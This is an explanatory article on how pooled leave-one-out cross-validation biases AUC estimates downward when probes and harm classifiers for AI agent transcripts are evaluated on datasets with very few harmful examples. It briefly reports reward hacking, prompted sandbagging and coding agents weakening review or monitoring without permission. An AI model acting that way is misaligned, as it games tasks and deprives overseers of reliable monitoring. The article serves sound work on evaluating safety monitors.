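# Pooled leave-one-out estimates on small labelled safety datasets: does label-mean bias distort the evaluation of probes and harm classifiers?

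## What is a pooled leave-one-out estimate, and why use one for rare harmful behaviour?

A pooled leave-one-out estimate uses the same small set of labelled examples to train a classifier and to measure how well it performs. The evaluator sets one example aside, trains the classifier on the others, scores the held-out example, and repeats this for every example in the set. The evaluator then pools the held-out scores and computes one figure for how well the classifier tells the two classes apart. The procedure is popular in medical research, where few patients may have a given outcome. AI safety has a similar shortage because classifiers that detect harmful behaviour by language models need examples of that behaviour, and for some kinds of harm almost none exist.

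Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, and reviewers have labelled 5 as harmful and 995 as harmless. The team wants a detector for harmful transcripts and needs to know how good it is before relying on it. Below, N is the number of labelled examples (here 1,000) and k is the number of positives, meaning harmful examples (here 5).

The case is invented, but its scarcity of harmful examples is realistic. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, holds 10,919 agent transcripts. Only 103 are unprompted examples of reward hacking, where a model gets round the rules of a task instead of doing it. METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and had to prompt models to produce them. These counts are not base rates, because METR searched for suspicious keywords and anomalous scores.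 *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, gives a closer estimate of a base rate. A language model using a rubric found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 260 sessions, on average, to find five such cases.

### Probes and harm classifiers

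The team's detector could be a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. These are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The monitored model computes them anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyberattack misuse. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that a probe usually needs only tens to hundreds of labelled examples, but that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts one most wants to monitor.

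A harm classifier does the same job from inputs, outputs or whole transcripts. Llama Guard and WildGuard, for example, are language models built to flag unsafe content. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trains both further on pairs of prompts and responses, only 3.6% of which are harmful.

The simplest probe is linear. It averages the activations over a transcript into one vector x and computes

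score = w · x + b,

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a single learned number, the intercept. The usual training method, logistic regression, treats the score as log-odds: if p is the predicted probability of harm, the score equals ln(p / (1 − p)). Even odds give a score of 0, and a probability of 0.5% gives about −5.3. The intercept adds the same amount to every transcript's score, so within one probe it has no effect on which transcript ranks above which. It does carry information about how common harm was in training. If the weights were all zero, an ordinary logistic regression would set b to the log-odds of the training label mean, the share of positives among the examples it was trained on. In the team's case that is −5.3 for every transcript.

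Probes also need regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Activation vectors often have thousands of entries, more than the team has transcripts, so a linear probe can almost always separate its training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Without a penalty, the weights then grow without limit. Ridge (L2) regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen strength, to the quantity that training minimises. This keeps the weights small and also moves the predicted probabilities towards the training label mean.

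### Testing with five positives

Testing a classifier on its own training data can give a misleading score. *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, notes that a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly but predict nothing useful about new data. The standard remedy is to divide the examples into training data and test data.

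A single train/test split works poorly with only five positives. If the team draws 200 of its 1,000 transcripts at random for testing, there is about a one in three chance that the test set contains none of the five harmful ones. Stratification, which keeps class shares equal across the parts of a split, would guarantee exactly one harmful test transcript. But the measured detection rate could then only be 0% or 100%, and the team would lose a fifth of its harmful examples for training. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) similarly note in *Model validation in machine learning* that an 80/20 split can be adequate for 100,000 independent samples but unusable for 50 patients with five positive cases.

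Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this case of a few positives against hundreds or thousands of negatives. They kept no separate validation set for tuning their main probes, reasoning that nobody with a handful of misaligned examples could spare any. Their results also give the team a reason to keep all its harmless transcripts. With one to ten positives, training on many negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the AUC (a measure of ranking quality, defined below) of their five best probes by 0.045 on a spam task and by 0.055 on an honesty task. But they simulated the scarcity. Their benchmarks contained plenty of spam and dishonest answers, so they could score those probes on a separate, balanced test set, which a team with only five positives in total cannot do.

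Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, but never in the same round. In k-fold cross-validation (where k is the number of parts, not the number of positives), the evaluator divides the data into equal parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. The rare class limits the number of folds. With only five harmful transcripts, at least five of ten folds would contain none. Stratified five-fold cross-validation would put one harmful transcript in each fold, and each probe would train on 4 harmful and 796 harmless transcripts.

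Leave-one-out cross-validation puts one example in each fold, so the team trains 1,000 probes, each on 999 transcripts. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, give the usual reason for using it, which is that it leaves nearly all the examples available for training when each one is expensive. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias...*, add that it still runs where five or ten folds may fail because some part of the data contains only one class. Software also influences the choice, since in the SAS versions they checked, the logistic regression procedure's only built-in cross-validation was an approximation to leave-one-out.

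Leave-one-out saves less training data than it seems to in the team's case. When a harmful transcript is held out, the probe still learns from only four others, as in stratified five-fold cross-validation. Leave-one-out does let the probe train on 199 more harmless transcripts, and its result doesn't depend on a random partition.

### AUC and average precision

A probe gives scores, and a monitor raises an alarm when a score passes some threshold. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows what happens as the threshold moves: it plots the share of harmful transcripts caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged. The area under this curve, the AUC, has a simpler reading as a count over pairs. Take every possible pair of one harmful and one harmless transcript. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting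 half. In symbols,

AUC = 1 / (k(N − k)) × Σ H(f(i) − f(j)),

where the sum runs over every harmful transcript i and every harmless transcript j, f is the score, and H is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for zero and 0 for a negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average. Medical papers call the same quantity the c-statistic. The team has 5 × 995 = 4,975 pairs.

Average precision combines precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful transcripts that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold one transcript at a time traces a precision-recall curve. Average precision summarises this curve as the sum of the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall. If no transcripts have tied scores, this equals the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the harmful transcripts.

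Six transcripts, two of them harmful, are enough to work through both measures.

| Rank | Score | Label | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | harmful | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | harmless | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | harmful | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | harmless | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | harmless | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | harmless | 2/6 | 2/2 |

There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript. The first harmful transcript ranks above all four harmless ones and the second ranks above three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. The average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.83. The scikit-learn documentation page *average_precision_score* gives an example with the same order at the top but only two harmless items. Its average precision is also 0.83, but its AUC would be 3/4. Adding harmless transcripts at the bottom of the list raises the AUC but doesn't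 change the average precision. An error at the top lowers average precision more than the AUC. If the first two transcripts in the table changed places, the AUC would fall by 0.125, to 0.75, and the average precision by 0.25, to 0.58.

AUC and average precision differ even more when positives are rare. Suppose the team's five harmful transcripts have 0, 3, 10, 50 and 200 harmless ones ranked above them. The probe ranks the harmless transcript higher in only 263 of its 4,975 harmful-harmless pairs, for an AUC of 0.95, yet its average precision is 0.35. Random scores would give an average precision of roughly the share of positives, here 0.005. Baygin and colleagues isolate the effect by adding negatives while holding the distribution of scores within each class fixed. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the AUC is 0.934 and the average precision is 0.918. With 1,900 negatives instead, the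 AUC is still 0.934, but the average precision drops to 0.463.

### Pooling and averaging

Cross-validation produces several models. To get one AUC from their scores, an evaluator can either compute an AUC within each test fold and average the results, or pool the held-out scores from all folds and compute a single AUC. The team could do either with stratified five-fold cross-validation. Averaging would use 5 × 199 = 995 pairs, with the same probe scoring both examples in each pair. Pooling would use all 4,975 pairs, most of which combine examples from different folds.

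Leave-one-out removes the choice. A test fold with one transcript contains no pair, so it has no AUC, and there is nothing to average. (Accuracy and squared error do exist for a single example, and for them pooling and averaging give the same answer.) Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, write the leave-one-out AUC with the same sum as before, except that f(i) − f(j) becomes

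f₋ᵢ(i) − f₋ⱼ(j),

where f₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i. The two subscripts are never equal. All 4,975 of the team's comparisons therefore set a score from one probe against a score from another.

Pooling scores from different probes can reverse a correct ranking, as in this invented example. The probe trained without harmful transcript A gives A a score of 0.40 and would give harmless transcript B 0.35. The probe trained without B gives B 0.45 and would give A 0.50. Both probes correctly rank A above B, but the pooled list contains A's 0.40 and B's 0.45, so the pair counts as an error. The second probe scores both transcripts 0.10 higher than the first, a difference that a change in the intercept can produce. Montoya Perez and colleagues single out the intercept as a source of bias in pooled estimates and consider the problem particularly severe for leave-one-out.

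Advice on pooling is divided. The scikit-learn user guide warns that its function for collecting held-out predictions combines output from several models, so the result is not an appropriate measure of generalisation error. Baygin and colleagues generally prefer the pooled curve as the primary result, because curves from separate folds have different sets of thresholds and a reader can recompute every measure from the pooled predictions. Pooling does make the results easier to check, but they can still be misleading if the models score on different scales.

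The differences in scale between the 1,000 probes may not cancel out, even though the probes share almost all their training data. They would cancel if they were unrelated to the labels of the held-out transcripts. But leaving out an example also shifts the mean of the training labels, and Austin and colleagues prove that this shift is always away from the held-out label. The team's pooled number may therefore be a poor estimate of how the probe would rank new transcripts.

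## Why does leaving out one example move the training labels against it?

A labelled dataset contains a fixed number of positives, so holding out a harmful transcript leaves the probe with four harmful examples to train on, while holding out a harmless one leaves it with all five. The training label mean is therefore always lower when the held-out transcript is harmful and should get a high score.

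### The arithmetic of the shift

Write y for the held-out label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The training label mean is

(k − y) / (N − 1),

which comes to (k − 1)/(N − 1) for a held-out positive and k/(N − 1) for a held-out negative. The gap between them is 1/(N − 1), whatever the value of k. In the team's case the two values are 4/999 and 5/999, or about 0.40% and 0.50%.

Subtracting the share of positives in the whole dataset, k/N, shows how far each round moves:

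shift = (k/N − y) / (N − 1).

Leaving out one example shifts the mean of the training labels away from that example's label. The shift equals the label's distance from the full-dataset mean, divided by N − 1. When positives are rare, the shift is much larger in the few rounds that hold out a positive. With 5 harmful transcripts out of 1,000, the training mean is about 0.1 percentage points too low for the five probes that score harmful transcripts, and only 0.0005 points too high for the other 995.

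The training label mean falls linearly as the held-out label rises, so the correlation between them is exactly −1. Austin and colleagues stress that this requires no assumption about the data, the model or the task, and that it also holds for continuous labels. A larger dataset narrows the gap between the training means but leaves the correlation at −1. Anyone who knew only the training label mean could identify the held-out label with certainty. This link doesn't exist in deployment, because a new transcript's label has no effect on a training set that already exists.

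A gap of 0.1 percentage points sounds too small to matter. On the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, it is larger. With 4 harmful and 995 harmless training examples the log-odds are −5.52, and with 5 and 994 they are −5.29, a difference of 0.22. If 500 of the team's 1,000 transcripts were harmful, the label mean would still shift by 1/999, but the log-odds would differ by only 0.004. The general expression for the difference is

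ln [ k(N − k) / ((k − 1)(N − k − 1)) ],

and for a large N with few positives it is close to ln(k/(k − 1)). It then depends almost entirely on the number of positives, so collecting more harmless transcripts would hardly reduce it.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain how the shift gets into the scores. They use Bayes' theorem to split a classifier's log-odds into two terms:

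ln [ P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x) ] = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] + ln (π₁ / π₀).

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how common the input x is among harmful and harmless examples, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes, which the classifier estimates from its training data. Only the first term depends on x. The second is part of the intercept, so it affects the ranking only in the pooled list, where it is −5.52 for every harmful transcript and −5.29 for every harmless one. A harmful transcript therefore ranks above a harmless one only if its first term is more than 0.22 higher. If the activations carry little information about harm, the first term barely varies and the second determines the order.

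Real classifiers follow this formula to different degrees, but a small example from Geroldinger and colleagues shows the effect in two ordinary classifiers. They took 20 observations of a single normally distributed variable and randomly labelled five as events. The variable contained no information about the labels, so any model trained on it would have an AUC of 0.5 on new data. Leaving out an event leaves 4 events among 19 observations (21%), and leaving out a non-event leaves 5 among 19 (26%). A model that ignored the variable would predict these two figures and get all 5 × 15 = 75 pairs wrong.

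Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, which has no penalty on the weights, did use the variable. Its predictions spread around the two training label means and overlapped, and its leave-one-out AUC was 0.17, or about 13 correct pairs out of 75. Ridge regression pulled the predictions towards the training label mean, and its AUC was 0. With one dataset of this size, chance must have affected the 0.17 to some extent. Chance is a poor explanation for the 0, because if every ordering of the 20 scores were equally likely, all five events would come last in only one of 15,504 orderings.

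### Predictors that ignore the data

Austin and colleagues isolate the shift with two dummy predictors that never look at an input. One outputs the training label mean. The other outputs the same number with a minus sign. The team's 1,000 transcripts would give these results:

| Predictor | Score of each held-out harmful transcript | Score of each held-out harmless transcript | Pooled leave-one-out AUC | AUC on new transcripts |
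|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative training mean | −0.0040 | −0.0050 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on the full dataset, either predictor would give every new transcript the same score, so all pairs would tie and the AUC would be 0.5. Leave-one-out instead gives one of these useless predictors an AUC of 0 and the other an AUC of 1. Austin and colleagues confirmed the AUC of 1 on randomly generated labels, with positives making up 10% to 90% of the data, though for leave-one-out the arithmetic guarantees it. It doesn't matter how far apart the scores are, because AUC depends only on their order.

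The negative-mean predictor isn't meant for practical use, but it proves that held-out labels leak into the training data and that the leak could in principle raise an estimate as well as lower it. Ordinary classifiers behave more like the training-mean predictor because they fall back towards the training label mean when the evidence is weak, so their pooled leave-one-out estimates are usually too low.

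Accuracy can fail in the same way. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis, 2018) gives the example of a majority-vote classifier, which always predicts the more common label in its training data. Suppose the dataset has 50 positives and 50 negatives. Leaving out a positive leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative", and leaving out a negative makes it predict "positive". Every prediction is wrong, so the estimated accuracy is 0% when it should be 50%.

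Kohavi's 1995 paper *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* introduced the example, using a majority-vote classifier on a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The classifier's accuracy should have been about 33%, but leave-one-out gave 0%. Because accuracy was the same in every fold, the standard deviation was zero and the estimate looked perfectly stable.

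Accuracy fails this way only when the classes are exactly tied. With 51 positives and 49 negatives, the majority vote would predict "positive" in every round, and its accuracy would correctly come out at 51%. On the team's data it would always predict "harmless" and its accuracy would correctly come out at 99.5%, while the training-mean predictor would still have a pooled AUC of 0. Parker and colleagues think researchers largely ignored the accuracy problem because it is so narrow. AUC's reputation for being insensitive to class proportions is deserved when one model produces all the scores, but a pooled AUC compares scores from models trained on different proportions.

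### Larger folds weaken the effect

Suppose the evaluator leaves out P examples at a time and j of them are positive. The training label mean is then (k − j)/(N − P). Its correlation with the test fold's label mean is still −1, but each example is now only one of the P that determine j. If the folds are random and small compared with the dataset, the correlation between a single example's label and its training mean is about −1/√P, or −0.5 for folds of four.

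Austin and colleagues measured the effect with the negative-mean predictor, on datasets of 250 to 300 examples with random labels. Its AUC was 1.00 with leave-one-out. With leave-4-out, it averaged 0.76 when half the examples were positive, and 0.88 when 10% or 90% were. With leave-100-out, it averaged 0.55, still significantly above the 0.5 expected from a useless predictor.

When one class is rare, the effect persists in larger folds. If 10% of examples are positive, about 73% of positives will be the only positive in their random fold of four, and about 73% of negatives will be in a fold with no positives, so the training mean still separates these two groups. The team's data are far more imbalanced. By the same reasoning, the negative-mean predictor would have an expected AUC of about 0.99 on the team's transcripts with random folds of four, and about 0.82 with ten random folds of 100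 transcripts each. The 0.55 from the simulations would greatly understate the bias for a dataset with five positives.

Large test sets don't remove the problem for accuracy either. Kohavi also split the iris data at random into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and repeated this 500 times. The most common species in the training set was always under-represented in the test set, so the majority vote's accuracy averaged 21.68% instead of 33.3%. Parker and colleagues note that bootstrap methods, which draw training examples with replacement, weaken the correlation between training and test proportions, but only to about −0.7.

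Stratification removes the shift only if the classes divide evenly among the folds. With five folds, each fold gets one of the team's five harmful transcripts, so the training mean is the same for every fold. With ten folds, five contain one harmful transcript and five contain none. The training means are then 4/900 and 5/900, and every harmful transcript is in a fold with the lower one. The training-mean predictor would give harmful transcripts the same score as about half of the harmless ones and a lower score than the rest, for an AUC of 0.25.

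Austin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained logistic regression on random data and left out five examples at a time. The mean AUC was 0.50 when the dataset had 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% positives, which are proportions a fold of five can match exactly. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the AUCs were all below 0.45. Parker and colleagues found that even very small mismatches were enough to cause substantial bias. In their example, 30 samples, half from each class, are split into ten folds of three, and no fold can match the dataset because it would need one and a half samples of each class.

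### Names and rediscoveries

Kohavi's 1995 paper described the problem as a failure of accuracy estimates. Parker and colleagues extended it to AUC in 2007, named it "stratification bias", and warned against using ordinary leave-one-out to estimate AUC on small datasets. They proposed a balanced version that keeps the training label mean constant. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues examined the problem through pairwise comparisons in 2018, and Geroldinger and colleagues confirmed the downward bias in simulations in 2023.

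The name "distributional bias" comes from a 2024 preprint by Austin and colleagues. The preprint cites Kohavi but not Parker or Geroldinger, and its "rebalanced" leave-one-out makes the same correction as Parker's balanced version. The published version, which appeared in *Science Advances* on 28 November 2025, adds a proof that leave-one-out makes the training and test sets statistically dependent. Anyone looking for evidence on the bias has to search under both names.

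Some researchers still pool predictions despite these warnings. For example, Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Manual of MEDiml*, evaluate their medical-imaging software by pooling the predictions from ten test folds into one ROC curve. They say this imitates leave-one-out and helps minimise bias. For AUC, the claim about bias is wrong, because pooling is what lets the shift affect the ranking. The effect on their results is probably small, since each of their five groups has at least 326 patients, with at least 79 in the rarer class.

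The leave-one-out routine built into SAS can also draw an ROC curve. According to its usage note, last modified in 2020, cross-validation gives an "unbiased assessment" of a model. In the note's example, which has 736 observations (396 of them positive) and one predictor with 16 different values, cross-validation lowers the AUC from 0.697 to 0.670.

SAS publishes the data, and counting the pairs explains the whole drop. There are 396 × 340 = 134,640 pairs of one positive and one negative. The model trained on all the data ranks 90,212 of them correctly. Another 7,252 pairs are tied because both observations have the same predictor value. Ties count half, so the AUC is (90,212 + 3,626)/134,640 = 0.697.

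Leave-one-out turns each of those ties into an error. When a positive and a negative have the same predictor value, the model that scores the positive has trained on the negative, and vice versa. The rest of their training data is identical, so the positive always gets a slightly lower score. Without credit for the ties, the AUC is 90,212/134,640 = 0.670, which is the figure SAS reports. None of the drop corrects for overfitting, because a single model applied to new data would again give such pairs equal scores.

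## How large is the error in a pooled AUC?

Leave-one-out lowered the AUC by 0.027 in the SAS example, and it lowers the AUC of a predictor that ignores its input by 0.5. For most classifiers, the drop is between these two values and depends mainly on how far the training label mean moves on the log-odds scale and how strongly the input separates the two classes.

Parker and colleagues split the log-odds into a likelihood term, ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), which depends on the input, and a prior term, ln(π₁ / π₀), which depends on class frequency. Ranking examples by the likelihood term alone would avoid the error, and they would prefer to compute ROC curves that way, but most classifiers output only the sum of the two terms or a score related to it.

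### The gap in log-odds

The gap g between the prior terms is the log-odds difference from the previous section, which splits into one term for each class:

g = ln(k / (k − 1)) + ln((N − k) / (N − k − 1)).

Each term is roughly one divided by the size of its class, so g is roughly 1/k + 1/(N − k). This approximation is a little low when there are very few positives. For the team's 5 harmful transcripts out of 1,000, it gives 0.201, while the exact value is 0.224.

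With N fixed at 1,000, g falls to 0.106 for 10 positives and 0.021 for 50. A million transcripts with 5 harmful ones would still have a gap of 0.223, almost three times the gap of 0.082 for 50 transcripts, half of them harmful. With a single positive, the gap is infinite because the probe that scores it has trained on no positives.

### From the gap to an AUC

What a gap of 0.224 does to the AUC depends on how widely the likelihood term varies. The simplest case has one feature x, normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is d'/2 for positives and −d'/2 for negatives, so d' is the separation between the classes in standard deviations. The likelihood term then simplifies to

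ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] = d' · x.

For positives this term has a mean of d'²/2, for negatives −d'²/2, and in both classes its standard deviation is d'. Now draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's term from the positive's. The difference has a mean of d'² and a standard deviation of √2 d'. The AUC is the probability that the difference is above zero:

true AUC = Φ(d' / √2),

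where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Pooled leave-one-out subtracts g from the difference in every pair, so

pooled AUC = Φ((d'² − g) / (√2 d')).

The table gives the results for a dataset of 1,000 examples.

| Separation d' | True AUC | Pooled AUC, 5 positives | Pooled AUC, 10 positives | Pooled AUC, 50 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.258 | 0.407 | 0.526 |
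| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Parker and colleagues call a separation of 0.5 a weak signal, 1 moderate to strong, and 2 very strong. With five positives, the weak signal almost disappears from the pooled AUC, while the AUC for the very strong signal drops by about 0.012.

The gap can reverse a pair only if the positive was ahead by less than g. A weak classifier gives most examples similar scores, so it has many such pairs. At d' = 0.5, the gap reverses about 615 of the team's 4,975 pairs on average. At d' = 3, the positives are usually far ahead, so the gap reverses about 12.

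The pooled AUC drops below 0.5 when d'² is smaller than g. With five positives, that happens to any classifier whose true AUC is below about 0.63. The threshold is about 0.59 with ten positives and 0.54 with fifty. So a pooled AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that a probe has learned nothing.

When the true AUC is high, the pooling error is small in absolute terms but larger relative to the share of pairs the classifier misranks. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.921 misranks 7.9% of pairs, and pooling with five positives raises the estimate to 9.1%. For a true AUC of 0.983, the figures are 1.7% and 1.9%. In both cases the pooled estimate overstates the share of misranked pairs by roughly 15%, which could matter to someone comparing two very good monitors.

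These figures are calculated, not measured. They assume that both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, and that the classifier has the correct means and variance and estimates only the class shares from its training data. They also assume that its score includes the prior term at full weight. The figures are averages over many datasets, and the result for a single dataset with five positives could differ greatly from them.

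For a real probe, the shakiest assumption is probably that the scores have the right spread. In the ideal classifier above, the standard deviation of the scores within each class, σ, equals d'. A fitted classifier can be overconfident, with scores spread too widely, or too cautious. If the intercept still moves by the full g, the formula becomes

pooled AUC = Φ((d' − g/σ) / √2).

The loss in AUC then depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. With a true AUC of 0.760 and five positives, the pooled AUC is 0.708 at a spread of 1 (as in the table), 0.750 at a spread of 5, and 0.466 at a spread of 0.2. Regularisation narrows the spread, so the pooled AUC of a penalised classifier can fall much further than it does in the table.

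### Simulations with a known true AUC

Parker and colleagues ran simulations that closely match the formula's assumptions, with one normal feature and a classifier that used the known means and variance. They drew 30 samples at a time, varied the share of positives from 10% to 90%, and repeated each setting 500 times with unstratified ten-fold cross-validation. When the feature carried no signal, the pooled AUC was well below 0.5 at every class share and lowest for unbalanced data, where some values were under 0.3. A separation of 0.5 reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

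They then kept the classes balanced and varied the separation and the number of samples. The bias shrank as the separation grew, until all the validation procedures gave the same average AUC. At a separation of 0.5, the bias of ten-fold cross-validation remained statistically significant in datasets of up to 60 samples. The formula for leave-one-out also gives a bias that shrinks with more samples: when the true AUC is 0.638, the pooled AUC is 0.39 for 10 balanced samples, 0.56 for 30 and 0.62 for 100.

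In practice a classifier also has to estimate means and variances. Parker and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimated values and a very weak separation of 0.2. With 50 samples, the bias exceeded 0.08, more than the standard error of a single AUC.

Geroldinger and colleagues simulated 12 scenarios by combining two dataset sizes (50 or 100 observations), two shares of events (25% or 50%) and three effect sizes (none, weak or strong), and generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario. Every dataset had five explanatory variables, with a mix of binary, ordinal and continuous types. They fitted logistic regression by maximum likelihood, with a ridge penalty, and with Firth's method, which uses a mild penalty to reduce bias in the coefficients. They approximated each model's true AUC by applying the model to 100,000 new observations.

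Of the five resampling methods compared, leave-one-out had the largest bias and the largest overall error. In the worst scenario, ridge regression's leave-one-out AUC was too low by 0.274 on average. An error of that size would give a useless model, whose true AUC is 0.5, an estimated AUC of about 0.23. In the same scenario, maximum likelihood and Firth's method had about a quarter of the bias, roughly 0.07. The differences between resampling methods were smaller with stronger effects, larger datasets and balanced classes, as expected from the formula.

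The classifiers in all of these scenarios are weak. *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, lists average true AUCs of 0.50 with no effects, 0.55 to 0.58 with weak effects and 0.65 to 0.68 with strong ones. "Strong" meant that the odds of an event doubled or halved between the low and high ends of each continuous variable. The separation in the strong scenarios is about 0.54 to 0.68, close to what Parker and colleagues call weak. The 0.274 is therefore evidence about classifiers that barely work, and it would be a mistake to add it to the score of a probe with an AUC of 0.9.

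The formula overstates the loss when there is no signal. With known parameters and d' = 0, all the likelihood terms are zero and the pooled AUC is 0, a loss of 0.5. Fitted models lose less because they pick up chance patterns in the training data, which don't improve prediction but do spread the scores, so the gap g is smaller relative to the spread. In a dataset of 50 with 25% events, g is about 0.11. A score spread of 0.1 would then give a pooled AUC of 0.22, and a spread of 0.45 would give 0.43. The losses, 0.28 and 0.07, are close to the worst figures for ridge regression and maximum likelihood respectively. Overfitting therefore masks part of the bias, which appears in full when a model correctly stays near the base rate.

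Austin and colleagues found a similar error on their own random data. Their regularised logistic regression should have had an average AUC of 0.5, but leave-one-out gave 0.23. They also simulated data with a real signal, generating labels from a linear rule and adding noise, and compared ordinary leave-one-out with the rebalanced version. The rebalanced version also drops a training example of the opposite class to the held-out one, which keeps the training label mean constant. The two methods gave significantly different results at every dataset size they tried, from 20 to 100 examples, and every number of features, from 1 to 200. The difference grew as they added noise.

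A probe's input has thousands of features, far more than the data in any of these simulations except one by Montoya Perez and colleagues. They drew 30 examples with either 10 or 1,000 features and scored them with ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. In their conclusion, they confirm the leave-one-out bias only for low-dimensional data, which doesn't directly support assuming an equally large error in a probe.

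### Real data

Geroldinger and colleagues also give a medical example in which the bias changes the conclusion about a model. A heart-disease screening study in Louisa County, Virginia, had 198 participants, 29 with diabetes. The model predicted diabetes from waist-hip ratio and gender. The association between waist-hip ratio and diabetes was weak and uncertain. A ratio 0.10 higher went with 1.9 times the odds of diabetes (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.58).

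Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.54 for both maximum likelihood and Firth's method, but 0.468 for ridge regression. At face value, the ridge model was worse than guessing and the other two were better. Every other resampling method gave the three models similar AUCs. With 29 positives, g is only 0.041, and by the basic formula the pooled AUC falls below 0.5 only if the true AUC is under about 0.56. A weak predictor's pooled AUC can evidently fall below 0.5 even with several times as many positives as the safety team has.

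The true AUC in the diabetes example is unknown because there was no large test set. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, avoided this problem by dividing large clinical datasets into many small ones. They fitted a logistic regression to each small dataset and measured the model's true AUC on all the others combined. For predicting Down syndrome, they made 50 datasets, each with 15 or 16 cases and 66 or 67 controls, and the true AUC averaged 0.886. For predicting emergency caesarean delivery, they made 150 datasets, each with 25 or 26 cases and 102 or 103 controls, and the true AUC averaged 0.681.

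Leave-one-out estimates were systematically too low in both. Smith and colleagues also compared leave-one-out with leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one positive and one negative together and scores both with the same model. The absolute error of leave-one-out was larger by a median of 0.010 for Down syndrome and 0.019 for caesarean delivery. The formula gives expected losses of similar size, about 0.007 and 0.02, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because absolute error also includes chance errors in either direction. The difference was larger for the caesarean datasets, even though they had more positives, because the signal was weaker.

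Austin and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using the classification datasets available from the public UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They kept the two most common classes in each dataset and drew 50 examples at random, to imitate the small samples for which people use leave-one-out. After they excluded datasets with too few numeric features or too few examples of a class, 49 remained. On these, regularised logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with the rebalanced version.

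The error varied between datasets, so the difference of 0.07 between these medians isn't the error in a typical one. The upper quartile was 1.00 with both methods, so many datasets had no visible error. The lower quartile rose from 0.60 to 0.69. With rebalancing, no model scored below 0.4, so some datasets went from an AUC of 0 to at least 0.4. For a true AUC of 0.81, the formula predicts a pooled AUC of about 0.80 if half of the 50 examples are positive, and 0.78 if only six are. Narrow score spreads under regularisation could account for larger losses.

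The contrast between easy and hard tasks was sharper when Austin and colleagues reduced each dataset's features to the first two principal components, the two directions in which the data vary most. The median AUC was 0.73 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.77 with rebalancing, but the lower quartile was 0.06 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.54 with rebalancing. In the hardest quarter of the tasks, ordinary leave-one-out made models that were roughly at chance seem to get almost every pair wrong.

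Published models are a more selected group, because researchers tend to publish the ones that work. Austin and colleagues reanalysed four of these models, using medians over ten bootstrap runs.

| Prediction task | Model | Ordinary leave-one-out AUC | Rebalanced AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.697 | +0.005 |
| Side effects of cancer immunotherapy, from T-cell measurements | Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.833 | +0.016 |
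| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.818 | 0.824 | +0.006 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, from blood tests | XGBoost, another tree-boosting method | 0.796 | 0.817 | +0.021 |

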